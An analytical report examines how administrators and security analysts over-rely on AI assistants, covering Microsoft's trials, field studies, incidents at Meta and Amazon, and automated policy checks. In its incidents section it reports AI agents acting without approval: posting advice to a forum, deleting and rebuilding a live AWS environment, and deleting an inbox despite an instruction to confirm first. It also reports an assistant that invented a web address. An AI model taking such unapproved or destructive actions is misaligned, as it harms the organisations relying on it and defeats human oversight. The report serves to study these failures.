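In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People who approve almost every small request may therefore still reject larger proposals. The gap doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully, because they may reject plans as a matter of taste or because plans are wrong more often.

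A suggestion to change a Conditional Access policy is probably more like a plan, while a name in an access review is more like a permission prompt. An administrator could therefore examine a policy change closely and still click through 200 names in an access review. Anthropic promotes automated approval but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and many administrator changes fit that description.

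## What trials with administrators and security analysts have measured

Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its AI assistants with administrators and security analysts. In the three most useful for judging suggest-only assistants, participants did better with AI help. Two of the three tested administrators but didn't measure how often they accepted wrong advice. The third had analysts sort suspected phishing emails, and included a few deliberately wrong AI verdicts among the right ones. When the assistant wrongly told analysts that an email was harmless, they missed the threat 2.7 times as often as analysts who saw no verdict.

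Microsoft sells the products it tested, and one of its researchers, James Bono, is an author of all three papers. The papers report several results unfavourable to the products, which makes them more credible. But Microsoft also chose the tasks and the scoring, and those choices determined which mistakes the trials could detect.

### Four tasks with the Conditional Access agent

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested the agent on 162 identity administrators from the freelance marketplace Upwork, 129 of whom reported more than three years in the field. Everyone worked in a simulated directory for a small organisation and could use web searches and other AI tools. In addition, 79 participants, chosen at random, could see the agent's suggestions. Participants who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending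 on their combined speed and accuracy.

They had read-only access, so they wrote down what they would change and nothing took effect. Each of the four tasks carried a maximum score of 1:

| Task | What earned a high score | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | Naming both policies | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing baseline policies | A high F1 score | 0.15 | 0.46 |
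| Plan a phased rollout | A good grade from a language model | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | The right policy and at least half the right users | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total | | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total rose by 48 per cent. Participants with the agent also finished in about 40 minutes, 35 per cent less than the 62 minutes taken without it. Microsoft's headline figure is a 43 per cent saving, because it compares the 40 minutes with the time the other group would have needed to be equally accurate, which is about 71 minutes according to an estimate from a statistical model.

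The second task had the largest gain and the lowest scores. Participants received a complete list of recommended baseline policies, such as one that blocks legacy authentication, and had to say which ones the organisation lacked. The F1 score combines precision (the share of an administrator's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that she gives):

F1 = 2 × right answers given ÷ (all answers given + all right answers that exist)

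Suppose six policies are missing and she names seven. If one of her seven is right, she scores 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, the average without the agent. If three are right, she scores 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, the average with it. In that second case, she has still named four policies that weren't missing and overlooked three that were.

An administrator who tripled her score this way would have good reason to value the agent but would still need to check its work. Yet participants spent less time on this task than on any other, a little over three minutes with the agent and four and a half without it.

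The 0.46 could mean that the agent's list was nearly perfect and many administrators ignored it, or that the list had errors and they copied them. Bono and colleagues don't report how the agent would have scored alone, so the trial can't separate under-reliance from over-reliance. They acknowledge that they didn't measure over-reliance. They also suggest that administrators put the effort they saved into validation and decision-making, but they didn't measure that either.

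The scoring would have missed some of the worst mistakes. An administrator earned full marks for adding new users if she chose the right policy and at least half of the right people, and the published rule has no penalty for including someone who should have been left out. She could have added the break-glass account and still received the full score of 1. According to the paper, 5 per cent of the rollout grade was for safety and rollback, but the grading instructions in its appendix include no points for them.

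The trial is still good evidence that the agent helps administrators find what they would otherwise overlook. A mostly experienced group scored 0.15 on finding missing policies by hand, so an organisation that rejects the agent because it makes mistakes may leave more policies missing.

### Finding facts and understanding settings

A year earlier, Bono and Xu (2024) tested Microsoft's chat assistant in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*. They asked 181 freelancers to troubleshoot sign-ins and devices and to explain device policies. Copilot has probably improved since then, but unlike the later trial, this one directly tested whether people understood what a setting would do.

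| Type of question | Maximum | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, scored by relevant facts found | 3 | 0.67 | 1.66 |
| Select all the answers that apply | 4 | 2.71 | 3.30 |
| Choose what a policy setting does | 4 | 1.80 | 2.01 |

Copilot users found about two and a half times as many relevant facts as the control group. But they answered only half of the questions about policy settings correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They also took about 25 per cent longer on those questions, although most of the delay came on the first one, when they may have been learning to use the tool.

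The weak result concerns what a change would do, which an administrator has to know before she approves it. For example, she can have a complete list of the policies that apply to eight accounts and still not know that one setting would stop label printers from signing in.

Bono and Xu reasonably reply that each multiple-choice question was scored all or nothing, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. They also point to the written summaries of a policy's likely impact on users, in which Copilot users included almost four times as many key facts. However, Copilot could write much of that summary itself, so a participant could hand in an excellent answer without understanding it, and the published method doesn't mention any deduction for false statements. Inexperience may also explain some of the low scores, since just over half the participants had managed devices for less than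 a year.

Participants rated Copilot more highly than the results justified. All of them agreed that it had improved the quality of their work. It saved an average of 18 minutes at equal accuracy, but 64.5 per cent believed it had saved them more than 20 minutes, and 41.9 per cent more than 30. Some may have been right, since 18 minutes is an average, but probably not that many. An organisation that surveys its administrators about whether an assistant works will probably get overly favourable answers.

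### Phishing verdicts with planted errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) created such cases for an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious.

The researcher started with 93 real emails, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so he planted errors by reversing some of its verdicts. For example, for a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, he borrowed the agent's explanation of why a genuine Microsoft 365 email was harmless. He also checked that nothing in the false explanation obviously contradicted the email.

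Each of 167 outside security analysts then sorted 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were correct for 23 of the emails, but it labelled one threat "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". The control group of 52 analysts saw no verdicts and received the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw each verdict with an explanation, and the emails marked "malicious" came first in their queue. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

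Bono told the second group that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" ones were correct. The planted errors matched those rates. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

| Agent's verdict | What the figures count | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Threats recognised | 88% | 82% |
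| "Malicious", wrong | Harmless emails called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Harmless emails recognised | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Threats missed | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Correct reassurance prevented many false alarms, and false reassurance caused many missed threats.

Bono writes in the paper's abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". That is fair, but the abstract doesn't mention that false "not malicious" verdicts raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points. In the discussion, he drops the word "malicious" and says that analysts don't simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts. A paragraph later, he concedes that they were less diligent about emails the agent had called harmless.

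Each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, and with groups of this size the 6-point difference for these false alarms has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the trial can't rule out that they also mislead people quite a lot. The same rough calculation puts the effect of false reassurance between 12 and 46 points.

Some of that effect may also come from the order of the emails. The planted miss was always among the 19 harmless emails later in the queue, where an analyst who had just seen a run of threats might relax even without a verdict. Results from the group that saw the same order without verdicts could settle this, but the published comparison of planted errors omits them.

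Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The planted errors here involved threats that the agent had actually caught, and analysts without help recognised 83 per cent of those threats. An email that really fooled the agent would probably be harder for people too, so analysts without help would recognise fewer of them and a false verdict could lower their accuracy by less.

The analysts had good reason to follow the "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that 19 out of 20 were right, and following them improved scores in the trial. On the 20 emails with that verdict, the control group's rates would earn an average of 15.7 points out of 23, while the rates of the analysts who saw the verdicts would earn 18.5. They gained more from the 19 correct verdicts than they lost on the wrong one, but only because missing a threat lost them just four points, and the harm to a real company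 could be much greater.

### When reassurance pays

The two significant results give a break-even point for any cost. A correct "not malicious" verdict raises the chance of a right answer by 21 percentage points, and a wrong one raises the chance of a missed threat by 29. Let *w* be the share of "not malicious" verdicts that are wrong, and *k* the cost of a missed threat in units of one false alarm. The gain and the harm are equal when

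(1 − *w*) × 21 = *w* × 29 × *k*

which gives

*w* = 21 ÷ (21 + 29*k*)

With the trial's ratio of four to one, the threshold is 21 ÷ 137, or about 15 per cent, well above the agent's stated error rate of 5 per cent. If a missed threat is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 21 ÷ 2,921, or about 0.7 per cent, and the same agent does more harm than good.

By the same formula, an agent that is wrong in 5 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts is worth listening to only if a missed threat does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. However, the trial had an unusually high share of malicious emails, and Microsoft found a share of only 12 per cent in live operations. At that share, an agent that caught 80 per cent of threats would be wrong in only about 2.7 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts, and the limit would rise to about 26 times.

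These thresholds are rough. At four to one, the threshold is 30 per cent if the true effect of false reassurance is 12 points instead of 29, and 10 per cent if it is 46 points. The formula also leaves out time and assumes that people would trust a worse agent as much as this one.

An administrator gets the same kind of reassurance when an assistant predicts that a change will have little impact. Suppose a false alarm means an hour spent on a change that was fine, and a miss means that 20,000 people can't sign in. The miss would then be far more than a hundred times as harmful as the false alarm. If administrators responded as the phishing analysts did, the prediction would have to be wrong less than once in about 140 times to be worth showing. Nobody has measured how administrators respond, so the 21 and the 29 could both be quite different for them.

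### Whether people should review the harmless pile

Microsoft's product closes emails that it classifies as "not malicious" without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and so add little protection for the time they spend.

His own results contradict part of that argument. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught the threat 54 per cent of the time, whereas nobody would catch it if the agent closed the email.

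Take 2,000 emails that the agent calls "not malicious", of which 100 are really threats. The table applies the trial's rates to three ways of handling them, and counts the cost in false alarms:

| | Threats missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 4 times | Cost if it counts 10 times | Cost if it counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes them | 100 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
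| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 46 | 266 | 450 | 726 | 4,866 |
| Analysts review them without a verdict | 17 | 665 | 733 | 835 | 2,365 |

Bono's conclusion holds at his own ratio of four to one, where closing the emails is slightly better than having people review them, even before counting anyone's time. Above a ratio of about five to one, it is better for people to review the emails with the verdict showing, and above about 14 to one, with the verdict hidden.

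Analysts who saw verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (Microsoft's table gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) At that rate, reviewing all 2,000 would take about 60 hours and catch 54 threats, or a little over an hour per threat. A bank that could lose millions through one stolen password would probably consider that worthwhile, but a small team with a long queue might well decide to spend the time on other work.

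The paper's other evidence for automatic closure depends on the agent's accuracy. The main results, 6.5 times as many threats found per minute and a 77 per cent better F1 score, assume that the agent makes no errors, and it made none on the 11 malicious emails in the collection. Microsoft's larger internal tests put its precision and recall at about 80 per cent. At that accuracy, and with 20 per cent of emails malicious, analysts would still find 3.1 times as many threats per minute. Between 78 and 87 per cent of the gain, depending on the scenario, came from analysts not having to read the harmless emails.

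With an agent that is 80 per cent accurate, the share of all threats caught (recall) would fall from 79 per cent in the control group to 70 per cent. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a drop of 4 points, which isn't statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains come without a loss of protection. But Bono had initially asked whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points, of manual work. The 4-point drop is outside that band, and the estimate is too imprecise to show that protection stayed the same.

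The Conditional Access agent already works a little like this, because administrators review only the gaps it finds and never see an account it wrongly classifies as protected.

### Security analysts at work

Field studies can show what people do when their decisions are real, but researchers rarely know which decisions were right. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students joined a university's security operations centre, the team that monitors its networks for attacks. They built an assistant that investigates alerts and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The assistant could look up information but not make changes. Six experienced analysts from the mostly student team then used it on 108 live tickets.

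Analysts kept at least part of the draft text on 91 per cent of the tickets, but agreed with the verdict on 67 per cent and kept the recommendation on 69 per cent. On 34 tickets they deleted the proposed action, often while keeping nearly all the evidence above it. Many of these disagreements rested on local knowledge. For instance, the assistant expressed uncertainty about a type of network tunnel that analysts knew students often set up for themselves.

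Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations ease the worry about blind trust. The direction of the disagreements makes that less comforting. Their published counts imply the following:

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Verdicts that analysts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 8 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 28 |
| Benign | 38 | 0 |

In 34 of the 36 changes, the analyst filed a milder verdict. Analysts never overturned an all-clear or added an action that the assistant hadn't recommended. This fits the phishing trial, in which reassurance misled people. But most alerts in such a centre are harmless, so the pattern may be innocent and all 38 benign verdicts may have been right. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't distinguish good judgement from missed attacks.

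One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the assistant had invented it. The researchers treat this as a sign of vigilance, which it is, but counting the errors people caught doesn't show how many they missed. By the end of the study, the heaviest user of the assistant said they no longer worked tickets without it.

Microsoft has also published results from live operations. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that adopting its AI tools was associated with a 30 per cent shorter average time to resolve security incidents. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, found improvements in all four of the other measures they studied, including the time administrators took to resolve conflicts between device policies. Both teams warn that other differences between adopters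 and non-adopters prevent a firm conclusion about cause. For example, a company that buys new tools early may also have more staff.

One of the four measures, how often teams had to reopen an incident, gives some indication of quality, but it only counts mistakes that somebody notices. If an administrator resolves a conflict between two policies by choosing the looser one, the conflict is gone, so the time looks good and nobody reopens the incident.

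There is still little independent evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, describes Microsoft's first Copilot trial, with 149 novice analysts, as a vendor's evaluation of its own product that nobody has independently replicated. The survey also covers a ten-month field study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common use, at 31 per cent, was asking what a command meant. An explanation can also mislead an analyst, but she still has to make the decision herself.

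### What practitioners say

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. The practitioners rated over-reliance highest, ahead of hallucination, mainly because they feared missing an attack. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. One manager said that when a tool works well, people skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

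Most interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms, which people could then dismiss. The phishing trial gives that preference some support, since a false alarm had no clear effect on analysts and a false all-clear had a large one. That approach wouldn't suit every administrator change, because a more cautious security tool may also be more likely to lock people out. Too many false alarms would also bring back the fatigue the tools are meant to relieve.

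Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday's review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, treats automation bias and complacency as consequences of automating work such as detection, triage and response. For *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday asked 720 analysts how they would divide tasks between people and automation. The analysts favoured doing a task entirely themselves or automating it fully, and had little desire for anything in between.

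A suggest-only assistant is in between. The analysts' preference makes some sense, because a person who approves proposals is responsible for work they didn't do. But the preference doesn't show managers which option would produce the fewest errors, and analysts may change their minds with use. At the university, analysts asked when their assistant would be back whenever it went offline for maintenance.

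### The missing trial with administrators

None of these studies measured how often administrators approve a wrong change. Two trials included administrators, but researchers planted errors only in a separate trial that had no administrators.

The effect on administrators may be smaller than the phishing trial found. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did the kind of task they do at work. An administrator may also take more care over a policy for the whole company than an analyst takes over the twentieth email in a queue. On the other hand, the phishing analysts were professionals doing a familiar type of task, and they had everything they needed in the folder in front of them, while an administrator often has to ask other people for information.

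Related studies give no rate of over-reliance. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge security alerts with four styles of AI explanation. Participants were right 71 per cent of the time with a plain-language reason, and 82 per cent when the reason came with a confidence level. Novices sometimes accepted the plain-language reasons uncritically. But Rajhans doesn't report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so the study doesn't show how often participants accepted its errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets out a test with 40 students and practitioners, but leaves it to future work for lack of resources and ethics approval. Thurner and colleagues call for a controlled comparison of junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and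 without AI help.

A trial with administrators wouldn't need to be much larger than those Microsoft has already run. Researchers could give half the participants a suggestion to extend MFA to eight accounts, including one that the company's records identify as its break-glass account. The other half would get the same records and choose the accounts themselves. The difference in how many people included the break-glass account would measure the suggestion's harm, and a similar comparison with a correct suggestion would measure the benefit. With about 80 people in each group, as in the Conditional Access trial, the researchers would very probably detect an effect as large as the 29-point one in the phishing trial, but they could easily miss a 10-point effect.

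## Incidents in which people acted on AI advice or let AI make the change

Until someone runs a trial with administrators, the closest evidence about real changes comes from things that went wrong at large companies. In March 2026, employees at Meta and Amazon followed wrong advice from AI tools. At Meta, this exposed sensitive data to other employees, and at Amazon it played a part in an outage of the shopping site. Two other well-known cases reveal less about over-reliance, because the AI did something other than advise on a change:

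| Incident | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system | Let the tool act, with broad permissions |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Gave advice based on an outdated page | Followed the advice |
| Meta, March 2026 | Posted wrong advice on an internal forum | Made the change that opened up the data |
| Patching outages, November 2026 | Found flaws in software | Installed fixes in a hurry |

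### The answer on Meta's forum

The Information, which broke the Meta story, had seen internal messages and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quotes The Verge's explanation that only the engineer should have seen the answer.

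The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the advice, and systems containing sensitive company and user data were open to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

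The agent posted an answer without permission, and a person made the change that exposed the data. Headlines about a "rogue" agent refer to the post, which exposed nothing by itself. If the agent had asked before posting, the engineer might have spotted the mistake, or found the answer convincing and approved it.

Accounts of the incident differ. The Information writes that the agent set off the alert by "taking action without approval", but in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton says the agent only answered a question. They mainly disagree about whether posting counts as an action. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes an engineer who put a routine query directly to the agent, and doesn't mention a forum. The forum version is more likely to be right, because it comes from the outlet that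 saw the incident report, and Clayton also referred to a thread. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours.

The follow-up reports don't include the question or name the setting the employee changed, so it is hard to judge how easy the mistake was to spot.

Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. She added that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or made other checks. That is probably true, but it suggests that one person's judgement was the main safeguard against a wrong forum post leading to a serious exposure. The employee also couldn't tell from the disclaimer whether the answer was correct.

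The incident is a clear case of over-reliance, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because the employee might have followed the same bad advice from a human colleague, and the reports don't include how reliable the agent's answers usually were. However, the employee could have asked a colleague whether they had tried the advice themselves.

Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. The same applies to suggest-only assistants, because a change that an administrator makes on their advice runs with the administrator's permissions.

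### An outdated page at Amazon

Amazon acknowledged that in one of several recent outages on its website and app, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

An uploaded file that gives an old date for a migration has the same weakness. An engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed when a colleague last edited it, but advice that an AI tool has just written from that page can look current.

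Amazon also maintained that the cause of this outage was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Amazon was probably explaining why the error did so much damage, rather than denying that the AI's advice contributed to the engineer's mistake.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a single week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the second didn't. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised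 "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

The deletion could mean that Amazon removed an embarrassing finding, or that somebody corrected a careless draft. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That denial and Treadwell's note could both be true if the extra friction applies to everyone. Amazon also doesn't say which outage followed the bad advice, so there is no good basis for blaming the six-hour failure on AI.

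### The deletion at Amazon Web Services

The earlier dispute concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro's solution to the problem was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live set-up a service runs on.

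In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

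These accounts are mostly compatible. The engineer had too much access and let Kiro use it, and nobody stopped the deletion. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output didn't go through the usual approval.

An AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers let Kiro resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody assessed a proposal before it deleted the environment. The incident is therefore better evidence about permissions and delegation than about people accepting bad suggestions. An agent working under an engineer's role may quickly use an excess permission that the engineer has held for years without using.

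Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with a manual change. That is true, but the role explains only why Kiro was able to delete the live environment, not why it chose to. An engineer with the same access could have done the same, but would probably have tried a smaller fix first.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer could previously change them without review. Telling an AI agent to ask before acting can be less effective than limiting its access. NDTV reports that Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, told an AI agent to confirm with her before taking any action, but it deleted her entire inbox anyway.

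Several employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in two recent disruptions. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was disputing where the event happened, but someone who read only its first statement could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

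### The patching outages of November 2026

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, several large banks, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. AI tools had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and organisations were rushing to patch them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and banking outages to badly implemented patches.

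That explanation fits some cases better than others. Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* lists the causes the organisations gave. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer, and said the outage didn't stem from AI or agents. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Clayton also told a congressional committee there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

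The evidence for an increased workload is much stronger. According to The Business Times, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies about 60 then. Suppose an administrator needs ten minutes to test each fix:

60 × 10 minutes = 10 hours

1,200 × 10 minutes = 200 hours

The second figure is more than a month's work for one person. Few organisations use every Microsoft product, and many fixes arrive together, so the increase for any one administrator is probably smaller. It is still large enough that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching, Forlini reports.

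Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, gave Forlini an explanation that does involve over-reliance: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." That would resemble approving MFA for eight accounts without learning that two belong to printers. But Shah was commenting as an outsider, and Forlini writes that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people approving fixes, or whether they approved many at once without proper vetting.

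From what is known, the outages are evidence of heavy workload, not over-reliance on AI. The AI tools appear to have identified the flaws correctly, but a fix, or the testing of it, failed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Time pressure made pathologists rely more on AI in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. It may have done the same here, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

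Installing a patch that breaks something can also be a sound decision. Steinhauer compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison is most convincing for flaws that attackers are likely to use. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. That share would be higher without patching, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Even so, a tool that marked every flaw as urgent would lead administrators to skip testing many fixes that could have waited a few days.

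### Why incidents can't give a rate

None of these cases involved a lockout or excessive permissions after an administrator approved a ready-made change from a suggest-only assistant. Meta's case comes closest because the employee's change gave people access they shouldn't have had, but the employee was following a forum post. The lack of examples is weak evidence about how common such errors are, because outsiders would have trouble recognising them.

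One reason is that the record of a change may omit the advice behind it. If an administrator asks a chat assistant how to fix a sign-in problem and then edits the policy by hand, the log will normally show only her name and the new setting. If 300 people can't sign in the next morning, her colleagues will probably call it human error. Even an approval inside the product can be hard to trace, as the conflicting descriptions of Microsoft's audit logs show.

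Severity also affects which cases become public. The reporting on Meta and Amazon relied on internal documents or unnamed employees, and journalists are unlikely to investigate an unnecessary permission that nobody has misused. News reports therefore probably overrepresent sudden failures. They also leave out employees who followed an AI tool's answer and solved the problem.

Incident databases inherit these weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta case, *Incident 1471* (2026), relies on a single press report. It dates the incident to 18 March, but this may be the date of the news coverage, since the report says the exposure happened "last week". The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* has an AI-generated summary in which the agent "acted without approval". Researchers using such summaries to count harmful actions by autonomous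 agents could include the Meta case, even though a person made the change.

Surveys don't supply the missing rate either. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, in which 39 per cent of respondents said AI agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Those respondents may have seen one incident in millions of actions or one every week, and the figure covers what agents did rather than which suggestions people approved.

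Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show what would have happened without AI. Both of the lockouts described on Microsoft's support forum came from changes that people made themselves. Suppose a company traces every change it made in a year, along with every incident that followed:

| | Suggested by AI | Devised by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents | 12 | 5 |
| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 1.5 | 2.5 |

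AI suggestions led to 12 of the 17 incidents, but a change that staff devised was more likely to go wrong than one the assistant suggested. This doesn't prove that the assistant was safer, because staff may have kept the hardest changes for themselves. The company would have to compare changes of similar difficulty, which it can do only if it records the source of every change, including those that caused no trouble.

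## Which checks catch a wrong suggestion

Software can check a suggested change against the organisation's written requirements, but it can't find a fault that depends on something nobody wrote down. Catching those faults takes an attentive reviewer who knows the relevant facts. Some faults will get past every check, so how quickly the organisation can undo a change also matters.

Consider a second attempt at the eight accounts without MFA. The administrator has discovered that two of them belong to label printers, so she gives the assistant new instructions. It should require MFA for the eight accounts but exempt the two printers, only when they sign in from the warehouse and only until their replacement on 30 June. The new draft has five faults:

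| What the assistant drafted | What happens if she approves it |
|---|---|
| Exempts the whole "Warehouse devices" group | Twelve other accounts no longer need MFA |
| Exempts them wherever they sign in | A thief can use a printer's password from anywhere |
| Sets no end date | The exemption outlasts the printers |
| Overwrites the old list of exemptions | Both break-glass accounts now need MFA, so an MFA failure could shut them out too |
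| Covers the payroll supplier immediately | The company breaks a contract that requires 60 days' notice |

Most of the research on automated checks uses other policy languages, so its error rates may not carry over to Conditional Access.

### Comparing access before and after

An access comparison works out who could do what under the old and new versions of a policy, however they are worded. Here it would show two changes the administrator didn't ask for: 12 accounts no longer need MFA, and two break-glass accounts now do. It would miss the location fault, because the printers could already sign in from anywhere without MFA. It would also miss the lack of an end date if it compares access only on the day of the change. It would list the supplier among the accounts that now need MFA, as the administrator requested.

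AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a tool of this kind for Amazon's cloud. An administrator who edits a policy can check whether the new version grants any access the old one didn't, and the tool highlights the statement responsible. AWS charges for each check. On its security blog, AWS explains how to run the checks automatically whenever a developer proposes a change to shared files. In one example, a policy fails because it would let someone stop or delete the audit log.

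A check for new access won't detect a lockout, because a change that only removes access passes it. The check also flags access the administrator meant to grant, so someone who grants access all day may learn to ignore its warnings.

People seem to review policies much better when they can see the resulting access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a user study in which 41 software engineers and graduate students reviewed cloud policies as raw text and then with a tool that calculates which files a policy makes available. One policy contained several narrow rules and one rule that opened every storage bucket. Only 25 participants correctly listed everything it allowed when they read the raw text, but all 41 did with the tool.

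The study's headline result, a rise from 39 to 93 per cent, comes from a different task, in which two policies looked different but allowed the same access. Only 16 people recognised from the raw text that nobody had lost access. That task measures false alarms, so the storage task is better evidence about over-permission. Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already seen, but Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the storage result only to about 33 people.

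An AI-written summary of a policy isn't a safe substitute for calculating the access it grants. The same researchers gave language models a policy and 20 requests, half of which it allowed. Reasoning models available in 2025 predicted 59 to 68 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers' tool uses a language model only to shorten the calculated result, and it discards the short version if the two differ too much.

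### Tests of who must and must not get in

An administrator can also list specific sign-ins and the correct outcome for each. For this draft, a printer in the warehouse and a break-glass account must get in without MFA. A printer account signing in from abroad, a tablet account from the same group, and a printer signing in on 1 July must not get in without MFA. These five tests would expose every fault except the supplier's. In Entra, the administrator can describe a sign-in in the What If tool to see which policies would apply to it.

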